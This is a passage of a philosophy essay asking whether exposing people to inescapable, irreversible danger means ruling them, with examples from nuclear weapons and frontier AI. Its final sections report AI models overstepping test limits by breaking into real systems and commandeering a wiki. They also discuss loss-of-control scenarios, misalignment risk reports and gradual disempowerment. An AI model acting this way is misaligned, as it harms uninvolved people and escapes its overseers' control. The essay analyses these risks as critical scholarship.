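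Oberdiek also thinks, as Maheshwari and Nyholm report, that people who impose risks on others act as if they had authority over those people's lives, which comes closer to ruling them. This seems right about the man with the gun, who treats his friend's life as his to gamble with, and it explains how he can wrong her without harming her. But acting as if one had authority over someone doesn't put that person under one's rule, just as a burglar doesn't come to own a house by acting as if it were his. Someone who could repeat the gamble every night, with nobody able to stop him, would much more plausibly be her ruler.

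### How large a chance is enough

Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. The same question applies to subjection in the exposure argument. If any chance of death were enough, every driver would rule everyone else in town and be ruled by every other driver. Airlines would rule the people who live under their routes. Passengers choose to fly, but people on the ground can do little to avoid a falling aircraft. Hansson notes that if everyone had to consent to every risk, people would veto each other's driving and heating until nobody could do anything.

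This is why the premise requires a "sufficient" chance. Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could justify any particular cutoff, since stealing even a pin from someone violates their rights. Risk regulators use cutoffs anyway. According to Hansson, the usual proposals for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and he found hardly any above 1 in 10,000. He presents these as levels people accept, which doesn't establish that people should accept them.

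A cutoff also needs a period of time. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death every day comes to about 1 in 2,700 over a year and about 1 in 35 over eighty years. The result also depends on what counts as one decision. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster, and stay within the stricter limit every time while exposing people to a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. It makes more sense to apply the cutoff to all the risk someone has the power to impose.

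That also gives a sensible answer about driving. Suppose each of a town's 50,000 drivers has a 1 in a billion chance of killing a particular pedestrian this year. Together they expose her to a risk of about 1 in 20,000, but no driver controls more than a tiny part of it. The people who make the traffic laws control much more of it, but she is already subject to them because of the laws themselves.

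The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes Hansson's own solution, which doesn't use a cutoff. On his view, people have a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I am allowed to endanger you by driving because you are allowed to endanger me in the same way, and we both benefit from being able to drive to work. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination.

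Fairness of this kind may justify a risk, but it doesn't mean that people aren't subject to whoever imposes it. A fair tax system also works to people's advantage, and they are still subject to the tax laws. So the exposure argument needs its own cutoff, though the cutoff can be vague. Nobody can say exactly how many minutes make a train late, but a train three hours behind schedule is late. A vague cutoff is more of a problem if the remedy is a vote, because a person either has a vote or doesn't, and someone has to decide which side of the line each case falls on.

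### Separate risks and shared ones

Suppose a new food preservative gives each of the world's eight billion people a separate 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying. Suppose also that a physics experiment has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone at once. Nobody can avoid either danger. The usual calculation treats them as equally bad:

**expected deaths = number of people × each person's chance of dying**

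In both cases this is 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 8,000 deaths.

| | Preservative | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What will almost certainly happen | Between 7,600 and 8,400 people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Hansson explains why expected deaths are a better guide to the preservative than to the experiment. If compulsory seat belts would reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will survive each year, because chance mostly evens out over many accidents. Chance can't even out over a single catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people would reasonably accept more expected deaths to avoid a large disaster. They might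 prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do, though the first option has twice as many expected deaths.

These are reasons to fear the experiment more, but they don't show that people are more subject to the physicists than to the preservative's manufacturer. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and so is the exit ratio, which is 1. If subjection depends only on what a decision does to a person's own chance of survival, people are equally subject to both.

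Arguably, the manufacturer has more power than the physicists. If it knows the odds, it knows that its decision will kill about 8,000 people, whereas the physicists can be nearly certain that theirs will kill nobody. But the experiment puts more at stake for each person, even though her chance of dying is the same. Someone whom the preservative kills can expect her children to outlive her. If the experiment goes wrong, she loses them too, along with everything she hoped would continue after her death.

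The experiment also leaves nobody to correct the mistake. The preservative would leave billions of survivors who could ban it, but only if they noticed that it was killing people. Hansson compares chemicals that each kill five people in a thousand. One causes a cancer so rare that doctors can identify the victims. Another raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which researchers can't distinguish from random variation. About sixty million people die every year, so 8,000 extra deaths from ordinary heart attacks might never be noticed.

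People could, at least in principle, refuse the preservative individually but not the experiment, and this difference matters most for a claim to a say. A government could require shops to sell food without the preservative, and a shopper who bought it would leave everyone else's risk unchanged. The physicists can spare one person the experiment's risk only by cancelling it for everyone. An individual right to refuse would therefore give each of eight billion people a veto, so the only workable say is a share in one decision that applies to everyone.

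This makes a shared risk resemble a law, which also applies one answer to people who disagree. The resemblance supports the exposure argument, but it isn't enough to show that the physicists rule anyone, because the town that painted its only bridge an ugly color also chose one answer for everybody.

### Who may judge the odds

The probabilities so far have been stipulated, but in practice people disagree about them, sometimes by a factor of thousands. A cutoff is little use if nobody can agree whether a risk exceeds it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, lists who should define and evaluate risks among the main ethical questions about risk. These questions matter to the exposure argument because people subject to a decision are entitled to a say in it. If people are subject to a decision only when its risk is large enough, whoever estimates the risk also decides who is subject to the decision,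 which is the boundary problem again.

The people who create the risk have a reason to estimate it as low, because a low number would spare them from consulting anyone. If each exposed person made the estimate instead, anyone could claim a say in anything by being frightened enough of it. Experts are the natural alternative, but Hansson points out that they make mistakes, and that the chance of an expert mistake may be most of the risk for everyone else.

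Suppose engineers put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that their analysis is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. An outsider should then put the overall chance at about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the engineers' figure, even though the outsider thinks the engineers are probably right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way such mistakes happen. If a factory has three safety valves and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail looks like 1 in a billion. But a single fire could destroy all of them. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 10,000, the chance that all three fail is about 100,000 times greater than calculated.

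People can check estimates of common dangers against what happens, but only up to a point. Hansson says that studies of disease often can't detect an increase in lifetime risk smaller than about 1 in 100, which is a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 at which many people start to worry. For a catastrophe that would happen only once, there may be no record to check an estimate against.

Oberdiek tries to avoid relying on either the expert's private opinion or the exposed person's fear. As another reviewer in Jotwell explains, he thinks people must describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others, given the evidence. This matters because an act's probability of going wrong can vary greatly with how the act is described. The same test may have a tiny chance of going wrong when described as "a routine test" but a larger one when described as "the first test of an untried design."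 Oberdiek's standard gives exposed people grounds to challenge a convenient description, but someone still has to decide whether the challenge succeeds.

Values affect the estimates too. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticizes the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, for relying on the moral views of a small and unrepresentative group. One influential definition counts failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, even if people live well and sustainably for a billion years. Someone who accepts that definition might risk killing everyone to avoid stagnation, while most of the people exposed to that risk might see nothing terrible about stagnation. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to help decide which risks are worth taking.

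Their proposal can apply before anyone settles whether the exposed people are subject to the decision. People could have a right to see the evidence and have it independently examined whenever there is a credible case that a decision might kill them. Canadians near the border could then demand the plant's safety records before anyone had established whether the risk was large enough to give them a say in licensing the plant. Without such a right, the plant's owners could keep the estimate of the risk low by withholding the records.

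## What being ruled involves beyond unavoidable effects

According to the fifth premise of the exposure argument, people are ruled when a decision exposes them to a large and deadly danger, they can't escape it, and nobody could undo the harm. Rule needs nothing further, such as commands or threats. This is the hardest of the six premises to defend. A critic could accept that all three conditions are met and still deny that anyone rules these people, on the grounds that rulers tell people what to do. A woman living under a hazard may be frightened, but nobody has told her what to pay or when to be home.

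### Four ways to face the same danger

We can test the premise by keeping the danger the same and changing its cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone in a small country will die at once next year, and none of them can do anything about it.

The danger might come from an asteroid passing close to the Earth, or from a reactor upwind, just across the border. The reactor's owner knows the odds of a meltdown and could lower them with a stronger containment building, but prefers to keep the money. Or an engineer might have secretly buried a doomsday device under the capital. He could kill everyone in the country by pressing a button, and is sometimes tempted to, but he has told nobody and demands nothing. Alternatively, he might announce that he will press the button unless people keep a curfew, hand over a tenth of their income and stop criticising him.

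Nobody rules anyone in the asteroid case, because an asteroid can dominate us only metaphorically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about weather and disease, and describes domination as a complaint against other people.

In the reactor case, people have someone to complain about. The owner profits from a danger that others bear, and they can demand that he pay for the containment building. But he doesn't direct their lives any more than the asteroid did. If his recklessness made him their ruler, many polluters would be rulers too, and being ruled would be so common that it would hardly be worth objecting to. Theorists of domination worry about a similar problem, which they call "cheap domination".

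The secret device differs from the reactor because the engineer who owns it can use it to kill people on purpose. For Pettit, this is enough for domination, even though nobody else knows about the device. But it would be strange to say that the engineer rules the country, because parliament still passes laws, and people still obey or break them, as they would if the device didn't exist.

Once the engineer makes his demands, it would be strange not to say that he rules people, because he decides when they can leave their homes, even if parliament still meets.

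In that last step, people learned about the device and the engineer started giving orders. To separate these two changes, suppose a newspaper discovers the device and the engineer says truthfully that he has no demands. People would soon wonder what might annoy him. Editors would drop unflattering stories, and parliament might hesitate to raise taxes on engineers. He would be governing the country to some extent without giving any orders. But if he had wired the button to a random number generator that he could no longer influence, people would gain nothing by pleasing him, and he would be more like the reactor's owner.

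This suggests that the fifth premise is partly right. Rule doesn't require commands, but it seems to require more than exposure. The people ruled must have some reason to adapt their conduct to another person's wishes.

The engineer's demands make his rule obvious, but they also make the danger easier to avoid. While the device was secret, people could do nothing to make themselves safer. Now they can save their lives by obeying. A defender of the exposure argument can reply that people still can't escape the choice between obeying and dying. That is true, but then what traps them is a demand and a threat, and the premise is that people can be ruled without either.

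The table applies three theories to these cases, which none of the theorists discusses.

| Case | Does someone dominate them? (Pettit) | Is someone placed above them? (Kolodny) | Are they subject to a decision? (Beckman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | No | No |
| Reactor | Yes, if nobody can check the owner | Unclear | No |
| Secret device | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Device with demands | Yes | Yes | Probably |

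The last answer for Beckman is only "probably" because he is concerned with rules that claim authority. The engineer expects people to comply but might not claim a right to their obedience.

### Bending the will and removing options

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini distinguishes coercion, which works by bending people's will, from other effects, which reduce their options. This distinction helps explain the critic's objection. Suppose a mayor wants to keep people off a footbridge. He could fine anyone who crosses, so that a woman who would like to cross decides against it. Or he could demolish the bridge, which leaves her nothing to decide. The fine directs her conduct in a way the demolition doesn't, although she stays on her side of the river in both cases.

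Valentini doubts that this difference matters much for autonomy, because losing options can damage it too, sometimes badly. She seems right about the bridge. A woman with a sick mother on the other side could cross and pay the fine, but she couldn't cross a bridge that no longer existed. Death is a more extreme case, because it removes all of a person's options at once.

Pettit's definition of interference also covers both methods. On his account, one person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The mayor would interfere with the woman's choice if he demolished the bridge, fined her for using it, or lied to her that it was closed.

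A defender of the exposure argument could therefore say that it is arbitrary to count threatened people as subject to a power but not people who might lose everything without being threatened. But Valentini uses her doubt to attack the all-subjected principle. If coercion matters only because it damages autonomy, then coerced people have no claim to a say that other badly affected people lack. The exposure argument needs subjection to give people such a claim, since otherwise there would be little point in showing that exposed people are subject to anything.

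She adds cases in which people direct others without owing them a say. The police can force an intruder to stay out of her apartment even though he had no part in her decision to exclude him. A teacher can decide what is in an exam without giving the pupils a vote. So even if the critic is right that ruling people means directing them, that alone doesn't settle who is entitled to take part in the decision.

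The difference also matters to the critic because it affects what a power can be used for. Someone who can bend people's wills can raise an army, collect taxes and make opponents inform on each other, whereas someone who can only remove options can stop people from doing things, or kill them, but can't get them to do anything.

Suppose the engineer's device is an empty box, but everyone believes it works and obeys him. He now rules the country about as effectively as he would with a real device, although the box puts nobody in danger. The secret device endangered everyone but didn't let him direct anyone. Most people would probably say that the bluffer is the ruler, not the engineer with the secret device.

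Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, uses a similar case to argue that actual inequalities of power matter less than people think. In his example, everyone believes that some citizens' votes count twice, and those citizens use their supposed power to make others defer to them. In fact, a programmer has secretly set the machines to count every vote once. Cox thinks the society would be no more unequal if the machines really did count some votes twice, because the belief is enough to cause all the inequality.

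The bluff makes it harder to argue that, when the engineer's device is real, he rules people because he endangers them. It doesn't refute the fifth premise, though, which allows for other ways of ruling people.

### Being in danger and being placed beneath someone

Kolodny thinks talk of domination mixes up two complaints. One is that other people could invade our bodies or property, for example by killing us or locking us up. The other is that somebody ranks above us. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a short introduction to his book of the same name, Kolodny says that many familiar political ideas presuppose a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person. He thinks protecting people's natural rights and giving them a fair share of goods would not be enough to meet that objection.

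Someone can have a complaint about danger without having one about rule, and vice versa. A man who refuses treatment for a dangerous infection puts his neighbours at risk, but he doesn't rank above them. A servant in a great house may be safer than most people and still have a master. If Kolodny is right, a defender of the exposure argument may have mistaken a complaint about danger for a complaint about rule. The people near the reactor would still have a strong claim to protection, but they wouldn't have the kind of complaint that democracy is meant to address.

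Kolodny's theory leaves the defender some room, however. He now distinguishes two thresholds of superior power. Professors and flight attendants reach the lower one, so they must use their power for reasons that don't depend on their own interests, and with no more discretion than those reasons require. The state, or at least its higher levels, passes the upper threshold, where people must also have equal influence over how officials use their power. The reactor's owner runs it for his own profit, so he would fail to meet even the lower threshold's requirements. But it remains unclear whether exposing people to an accident counts as having power over them.

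If a company owns the reactor, Kolodny would also ask which people make its decisions, because he thinks only a human being can be anyone's superior. But he and Pettit both accept that a collective body such as a state can dominate people.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit first denies that republicans have misunderstood their own complaint. He says that words like "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and that people who have a master will object mainly to being vulnerable to him. Their low rank is a further problem that arises once everyone knows about his power. Pettit accepts that rank matters too, but concludes that the two theories describe different ideals, each with its own attractions, and that slavery and caste are bad enough to illustrate both.

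Pettit also argues that the ideal of not ranking below anyone is too easy to satisfy. His example is the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Torvald would no longer subordinate Nora if he were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted having this power, even if the law had not changed. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit, which seems to make her partly to blame if it continues. Pettit thinks she needs the law to take away her husband's power, whatever either of them feels about it.

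On this reading, subordination exists only if people register it, so the engineer with the secret device subordinates nobody. That would be an awkward result for Kolodny, since the engineer could kill everyone in the country. But the reading is open to question. One of the conditions Pettit quotes from Kolodny's book is that the more powerful person welcomes having the power, and it is Pettit who adds that the weaker person presumably notices this. Cox also quotes an earlier version of Kolodny's view, in which what makes greater power objectionable is that its holder isn't firmly disposed to refrain from using it out of respect for what others are entitled to. An engineer who is sometimes tempted to press the button lacks that disposition, whether or not anyone knows about him.

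A defender might cite Cox's example of a hidden society, the Illuminati, that rigs a country's voting machines and so controls its political decisions. Cox finds this objectionable but doubts that the members are anyone's social superiors, because it would be just as bad if they ran the country from abroad. The wrong seems to lie in their intentional control of the country's decisions. If so, people can be ruled without knowing who rules them. But the Illuminati rule through laws that people know about and obey, whereas the engineer with the secret device doesn't control any laws. Cox's example therefore shows that a ruler can be secret, but not that someone can rule people without regulating their conduct.

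The best republican case for calling the engineer a ruler is that he could start giving orders whenever he liked. A slave whose master never gives orders still lives by the master's permission, and something similar is true of everyone within reach of the device. On this view, a ruler must be able to direct people but need not do so. The reactor's owner can't direct anyone if a meltdown could happen only by accident, though he could if he were able to threaten to sabotage the cooling system. Under Pettit's broad definition of interference, the owner may still dominate the people downwind. But the further domination extends beyond the ability to direct people, the less it resembles being ruled.

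### Matters that belong to everyone

Sean Gray's idea of usurpation offers a better defence of the premise because it doesn't depend on orders or danger. Gray imagines an expert official who follows every rule and does exactly what is best for the public. Nobody can accuse her of acting arbitrarily, and people would probably have left the decisions to her if she had asked. They can still object that she never asked, because the decisions were theirs to make.

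The asteroid example supports the same point. Suppose a space agency could send a mission to push the asteroid off course. The mission would reduce the chance of an impact from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the remaining danger would come from the mission itself, which might push the asteroid the wrong way. The agency launches in secret and succeeds. It has given no orders and has made everyone safer. People might be grateful and still feel that the agency shouldn't have decided this alone for the whole country.

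If this complaint is about being ruled, the fifth premise is true, because the agency decided for everyone without directing anyone. Legislatures also settle questions for people who disagree about the answer. But there are two difficulties.

One problem is that Gray's definition of usurpation covers only matters that are wholly or equally one's own to decide, so somebody has to say which matters belong to everyone. Whether a whole country should run a risk of extinction is plausibly one of them. But the reactor's owner will say that what he builds on his own land is his business, and the definition doesn't show that he is wrong. Answering him requires a theory of which decisions people share, which is very close to the boundary problem that usurpation was supposed to help with.

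The other difficulty comes from Gray's account of why usurpation is wrong. He objects that it forces people to sustain, through their own activity, decisions they had no hand in making. He distinguishes this from crossing someone's personal boundaries, for instance by deciding what happens to their body. Exposing people to a risk of death looks more like crossing a boundary.

It helps to ask whether a decision-maker's plan would still work without the people it affects. When the International Monetary Fund manages a country's budget, it needs the country's taxpayers, and the engineer who demands a tenth of everyone's income needs people to pay it. But if everyone downwind of the reactor moved away, it would generate just as much electricity. Those people play no part in the owner's plan, though an accident could harm them.

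A defender could reply that this draws the line too sharply. Gray's examples of usurpation include companies that ignore the concerns of nearby communities and a city that quietly approves a building project, yet the neighbours of a building site do little to sustain it. People near a reactor may have to hold evacuation drills and pay for sirens and spare hospital beds. If so, they carry some of the owner's costs, which gives them a better claim to a say. But this claim would grow with how much they had to contribute rather than with the danger they were in. The owner could weaken it by paying for the sirens himself, without making the reactor any safer.

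The defender therefore has to choose whether usurpation requires people to sustain a decision. Most exposed people don't meet that condition, but without it the whole argument depends on showing that the decision belonged to everyone. Dropping the condition seems more promising, because the complaint against the space agency doesn't depend on whether anyone helped with the mission. But showing that the decision belonged to everyone would already show that everyone should have a say in it, without any need to prove that the agency ruled them.

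### When decision-makers share the danger

Many people would think better of the reactor's owner if he lived beside it with his children than if he lived on another continent. Kolodny's theory gives one explanation, since one of his conditions for keeping officials from becoming everyone else's superiors is that their decisions also apply to themselves.

Sharing the danger gives the owner a reason to be careful, and it shows that he doesn't value his own life above his neighbours'. But he may still have power over them, just as legislators govern even though they have to obey the laws they pass, and a ship's captain is in command even though he may drown with the passengers.

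Pettit's account of how a state can dominate its citizens explains why people are only partly protected when whoever endangers them shares the danger. A state might have the power to keep people inside its borders, to single some of them out for worse treatment, or to choose whatever laws it likes for everyone. Conditions such as making officials live under their own laws mainly guard against singling people out. Similarly, an engineer whose device would kill him too can't use it to kill only his enemies, but he can still decide whether everyone dies. Pettit also thinks such limits protect people only if somebody imposes them on the powerful, whereas the reactor's owner is free to move his family away.

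A threat is also less believable when the person making it shares the danger. People may doubt that the engineer would kill himself to enforce a curfew, and if enough of them ignore him, he stops ruling the country. But they may be just as exposed to the danger as before, since he might be reckless enough to press the button anyway.

The history of the atomic bomb is a reason not to expect much restraint from people who share a danger. Mian and Pelopidas (2022), in *Producing Collapse*, recount how the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe later said he had thought this "incredibly unlikely". On the eve of the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would happen, and some of the scientists were willing to bet. They went ahead with the test even though such a fire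 would have killed them along with everyone else.

In 1958, Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, reported on a war game involving seven million kilotons of nuclear explosives. He warned Eisenhower that an exchange on that scale might extinguish life on the planet. In the same letter, he said that military requirements called for as many nuclear weapons as the country could produce. According to Mian and Pelopidas, the American arsenal grew from about 7,000 weapons to about 20,000 in the next two years. Officials may have believed that a larger arsenal made war less likely and that this justified the danger. People in other countries, who would have died in the same war, had no chance to judge that for themselves.

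### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest real comparison to the doomsday device. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, told President Truman in April 1945 that the world would eventually be "at the mercy of such a weapon". Pettit similarly describes servitude as being at the mercy of someone's power. But people are at the mercy of a weapon only metaphorically, so it matters who controls it and what they want from everyone else.

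In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), van Buuren argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy even in countries that choose to have them. She tests them against three ways for citizens to control a government: electing representatives, organising through groups such as parties and unions, and taking part directly. Some of the obstacles to such control come from strategy, and governments could remove them. For example, states let one leader order a launch because they want to be able to retaliate within minutes. A government willing to retaliate later, or to make retaliation less certain, could involve more people in the decision.

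She thinks other obstacles come from the weapons themselves. An army needs soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to fight or can disrupt the war effort. A nuclear launch needs only a handful of people and is over too quickly for anyone to stop it. Voters can't punish a leader if the war has destroyed the state and killed most of them.

This creates a problem for Gray's account of usurpation. Citizens of nuclear states help sustain the arsenal through their taxes, but a launch doesn't operate through their activity as a conventional war does. If usurpation depends on making people sustain a decision, a leader usurps them less by launching missiles than by conscripting them. Yet they have more to fear from the missiles, and less chance of resisting, because the leader doesn't need their cooperation to launch.

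Van Buuren's last obstacle is that people outside the nine nuclear states have no say. Even if those states were perfectly democratic, she argues, only their own voters would decide how many weapons exist and what would justify using them, which she calls an oligarchy over the rest of the world. She thinks it violates both of the usual principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone should have a say because nuclear tests have already damaged the environment and people's health around the world, and a war could disrupt the climate and cause famine. The all-subjected principle also includes everyone, because nuclear deterrence coerces people by threatening to punish their governments' actions, and the weapons can reach anyone on Earth.

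Her argument from coercion works well for countries that nuclear states threaten. She discusses Russia's nuclear threats against Ukraine and a US position that allows the use of nuclear weapons against states that violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These threats restrict what a country can do, even though they target governments. They also depend on the people they endanger, since deterrence works by holding a civilian population hostage and would lose most of its force if the threatened cities were empty.

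It works less well for bystanders. Mian and Pelopidas quote the 1989 conclusion of a United Nations expert group that a major nuclear war could bring widespread starvation to "targeted and non-targeted nations". Suppose a farmer lives in a country that has no nuclear weapons, no nuclear allies and no quarrel with anyone. A war between two distant states could starve him, but neither state is trying to get him or his government to do anything. Deterrence between them would work equally well if his country were uninhabited, so his position is like that of someone who lives downwind of the reactor.

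Van Buuren could reply that nuclear states threaten every country that could attack them, including the farmer's, even though his government would never attack. Valentini points out that she was subject to British criminal law when she lived in Britain, although she was extremely unlikely to steal anything. By the same reasoning, people can be under a threat that they would never have reason to test.

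This is a fair reply, but it doesn't cover the famine. People under threat can stay safe by doing as they are told. The farmer's country could obey every demand the nuclear states had ever made and still starve because two other countries went to war. Even if he is subject to a threat, the threat isn't what exposes him to starvation. If inescapable exposure were enough for subjection, he would be more clearly subject to the nuclear states than the people they threaten directly, who can at least make themselves safer by giving in. Yet the people threatened directly seem more clearly subject to those states than he is.

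Allies of nuclear states are in a mixed position. Van Buuren reports that in the 1980s, nuclear weapons on Dutch territory were secretly replaced despite overwhelming public opposition and the largest protests in the country's history. Dutch citizens pay for the alliance, and hosting the weapons makes their country a target. Their government agreed to rely on American protection, much as Lazyland agreed to adopt its neighbour's traffic laws, but Dutch voters can't remove the American president who would decide whether to use the weapons. If the Netherlands left the alliance, its citizens would no longer help to sustain those decisions, but they would still be exposed to the famine.

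The two sides in a nuclear standoff may have less of a complaint about domination than the bystanders do. MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that domination makes little sense between equals, because it would involve neither a denial of equal status nor any kind of servitude. If MacRae is right, two governments that could destroy each other might be in terrible danger without either dominating the other. The farmer's government is much weaker than either of them and has nothing to threaten them with. This meets MacRae's requirement of unequal power, but neither of the stronger governments is using its advantage to govern the farmer's country.

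## Whether catastrophic AI risk is inescapable and irreversible

A farmer in a neutral country could starve because of a war between two distant nuclear states. The sixth premise of the exposure argument is that some decisions about frontier AI expose everyone to a danger just as hard to escape or undo.

Whether catastrophic AI risk is inescapable and irreversible depends on the kind of catastrophe. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI. Other writers worry that a small group could use AI to seize power. These four outcomes differ in who could escape them and what the survivors could repair. They also differ in whether anybody would have decided to run the risk, which matters because people can be subject to a power only if somebody holds it.

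### Lasting loss of human control

If AI systems took over the world's infrastructure and nobody could take it back, people couldn't escape by moving elsewhere, and the exit ratio would be at or near 1 for everyone. This scenario is irreversible by definition, so the factual question is whether a serious loss of control would last. People can switch off a misbehaving program if they notice it and it runs on machines they control. They would have more trouble switching off a system that had copied itself to thousands of other machines, or that hospitals and power grids could no longer do without.

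Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. It concludes that catastrophic harm of either kind from the company's internal use of its models is likely to be mitigated if it comes from forms of misalignment that are already known or that appear only in certain contexts. (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get bigger.

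METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't redact anything.

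The risk ratings have risen slightly. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) put the risk from an earlier model at very low but not negligible. In August, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

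Outsiders can check little of this. In a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. This may be a good reason, but the people exposed to the risk still have to rely on a judgment they can't examine.

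If people are safe mainly because AI models have limited capabilities, the danger grows when a company builds a more capable model. A sudden loss of control would then be fairly easy to trace to a decision, because someone chose to build and deploy the system.

A gradual loss would be much harder to trace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Companies would replace workers with AI because their competitors had. Governments that no longer needed people as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them. Each step might make sense to whoever took it, but nobody would have chosen the result, just as nobody chose for bequests to leave a few of Rawls's families owning nearly everything. People would be trapped, with nobody in particular to demand a say from.

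### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI models got into the real computer systems of people and organisations that had no part in testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from cybersecurity tests. The Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

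In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) adds a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known for many months before this became public. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides more important issues. He has a point, because saying that a model "went rogue" suggests that nobody made a decision, when people chose to run these tests, switch off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and, in the British case, connect the model to the internet.

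Still, nobody chose the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers were more like the reactor's owner in the earlier cases than the engineer with the button.

These incidents exposed people to danger without their consent, but on a small scale. The owner of a compromised system can change the passwords and remove whatever the intruder left behind, and Anthropic told everyone affected in its four cases. The harm was therefore mostly repairable, and it came nowhere near controlling anyone's basic life prospects.

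They are more worrying as evidence of how long a developer can not know what its models have done. One of the four break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The delay did limited damage here, but people can't switch off a dangerous system in time if they learn about it seven months later.

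### An AI-assisted pandemic

During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its harbours to infected ships, and nobody there died of the disease. In nearby Western Samoa, the New Zealand administration let an infected ship dock, and more than a fifth of the population died. People can therefore escape some pandemics, but whether they do may depend on where they live and who governs them. Money also helps, since an office worker can isolate at home more easily than a nurse or a bus driver.

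Death is permanent, so a pandemic is irreversible for its victims in both of Sunstein's senses. Societies usually recover from pandemics, however, and only one that killed nearly everyone would also be irreversible for humanity. Hardly anyone could escape such a pandemic.

The most useful estimates of the risk of a human-caused pandemic come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the yearly chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4% with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

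These safeguards therefore control about 1.1 percentage points of risk a year, but their effect on each individual's risk is much smaller and depends on how many people the epidemic would kill. If it killed 100,000 of the world's eight billion people, the safeguards would change a random person's chance of dying by about 1 in 7 million a year. If it killed 20 million, roughly as many as Covid-19, they would change it by about 1 in 36,000. The cutoffs that risk regulators usually propose, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, lie between these two figures, so under the same expert estimate the danger could fall below both cutoffs or above both, depending on the death toll.

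No single decision-maker controls this difference either. An attacker has to decide to make and release a pathogen, AI companies decide what their models will help with, and DNA suppliers and governments decide what to screen. The attacker is most to blame, but may not exist yet or may need help that only an AI company's model can provide.

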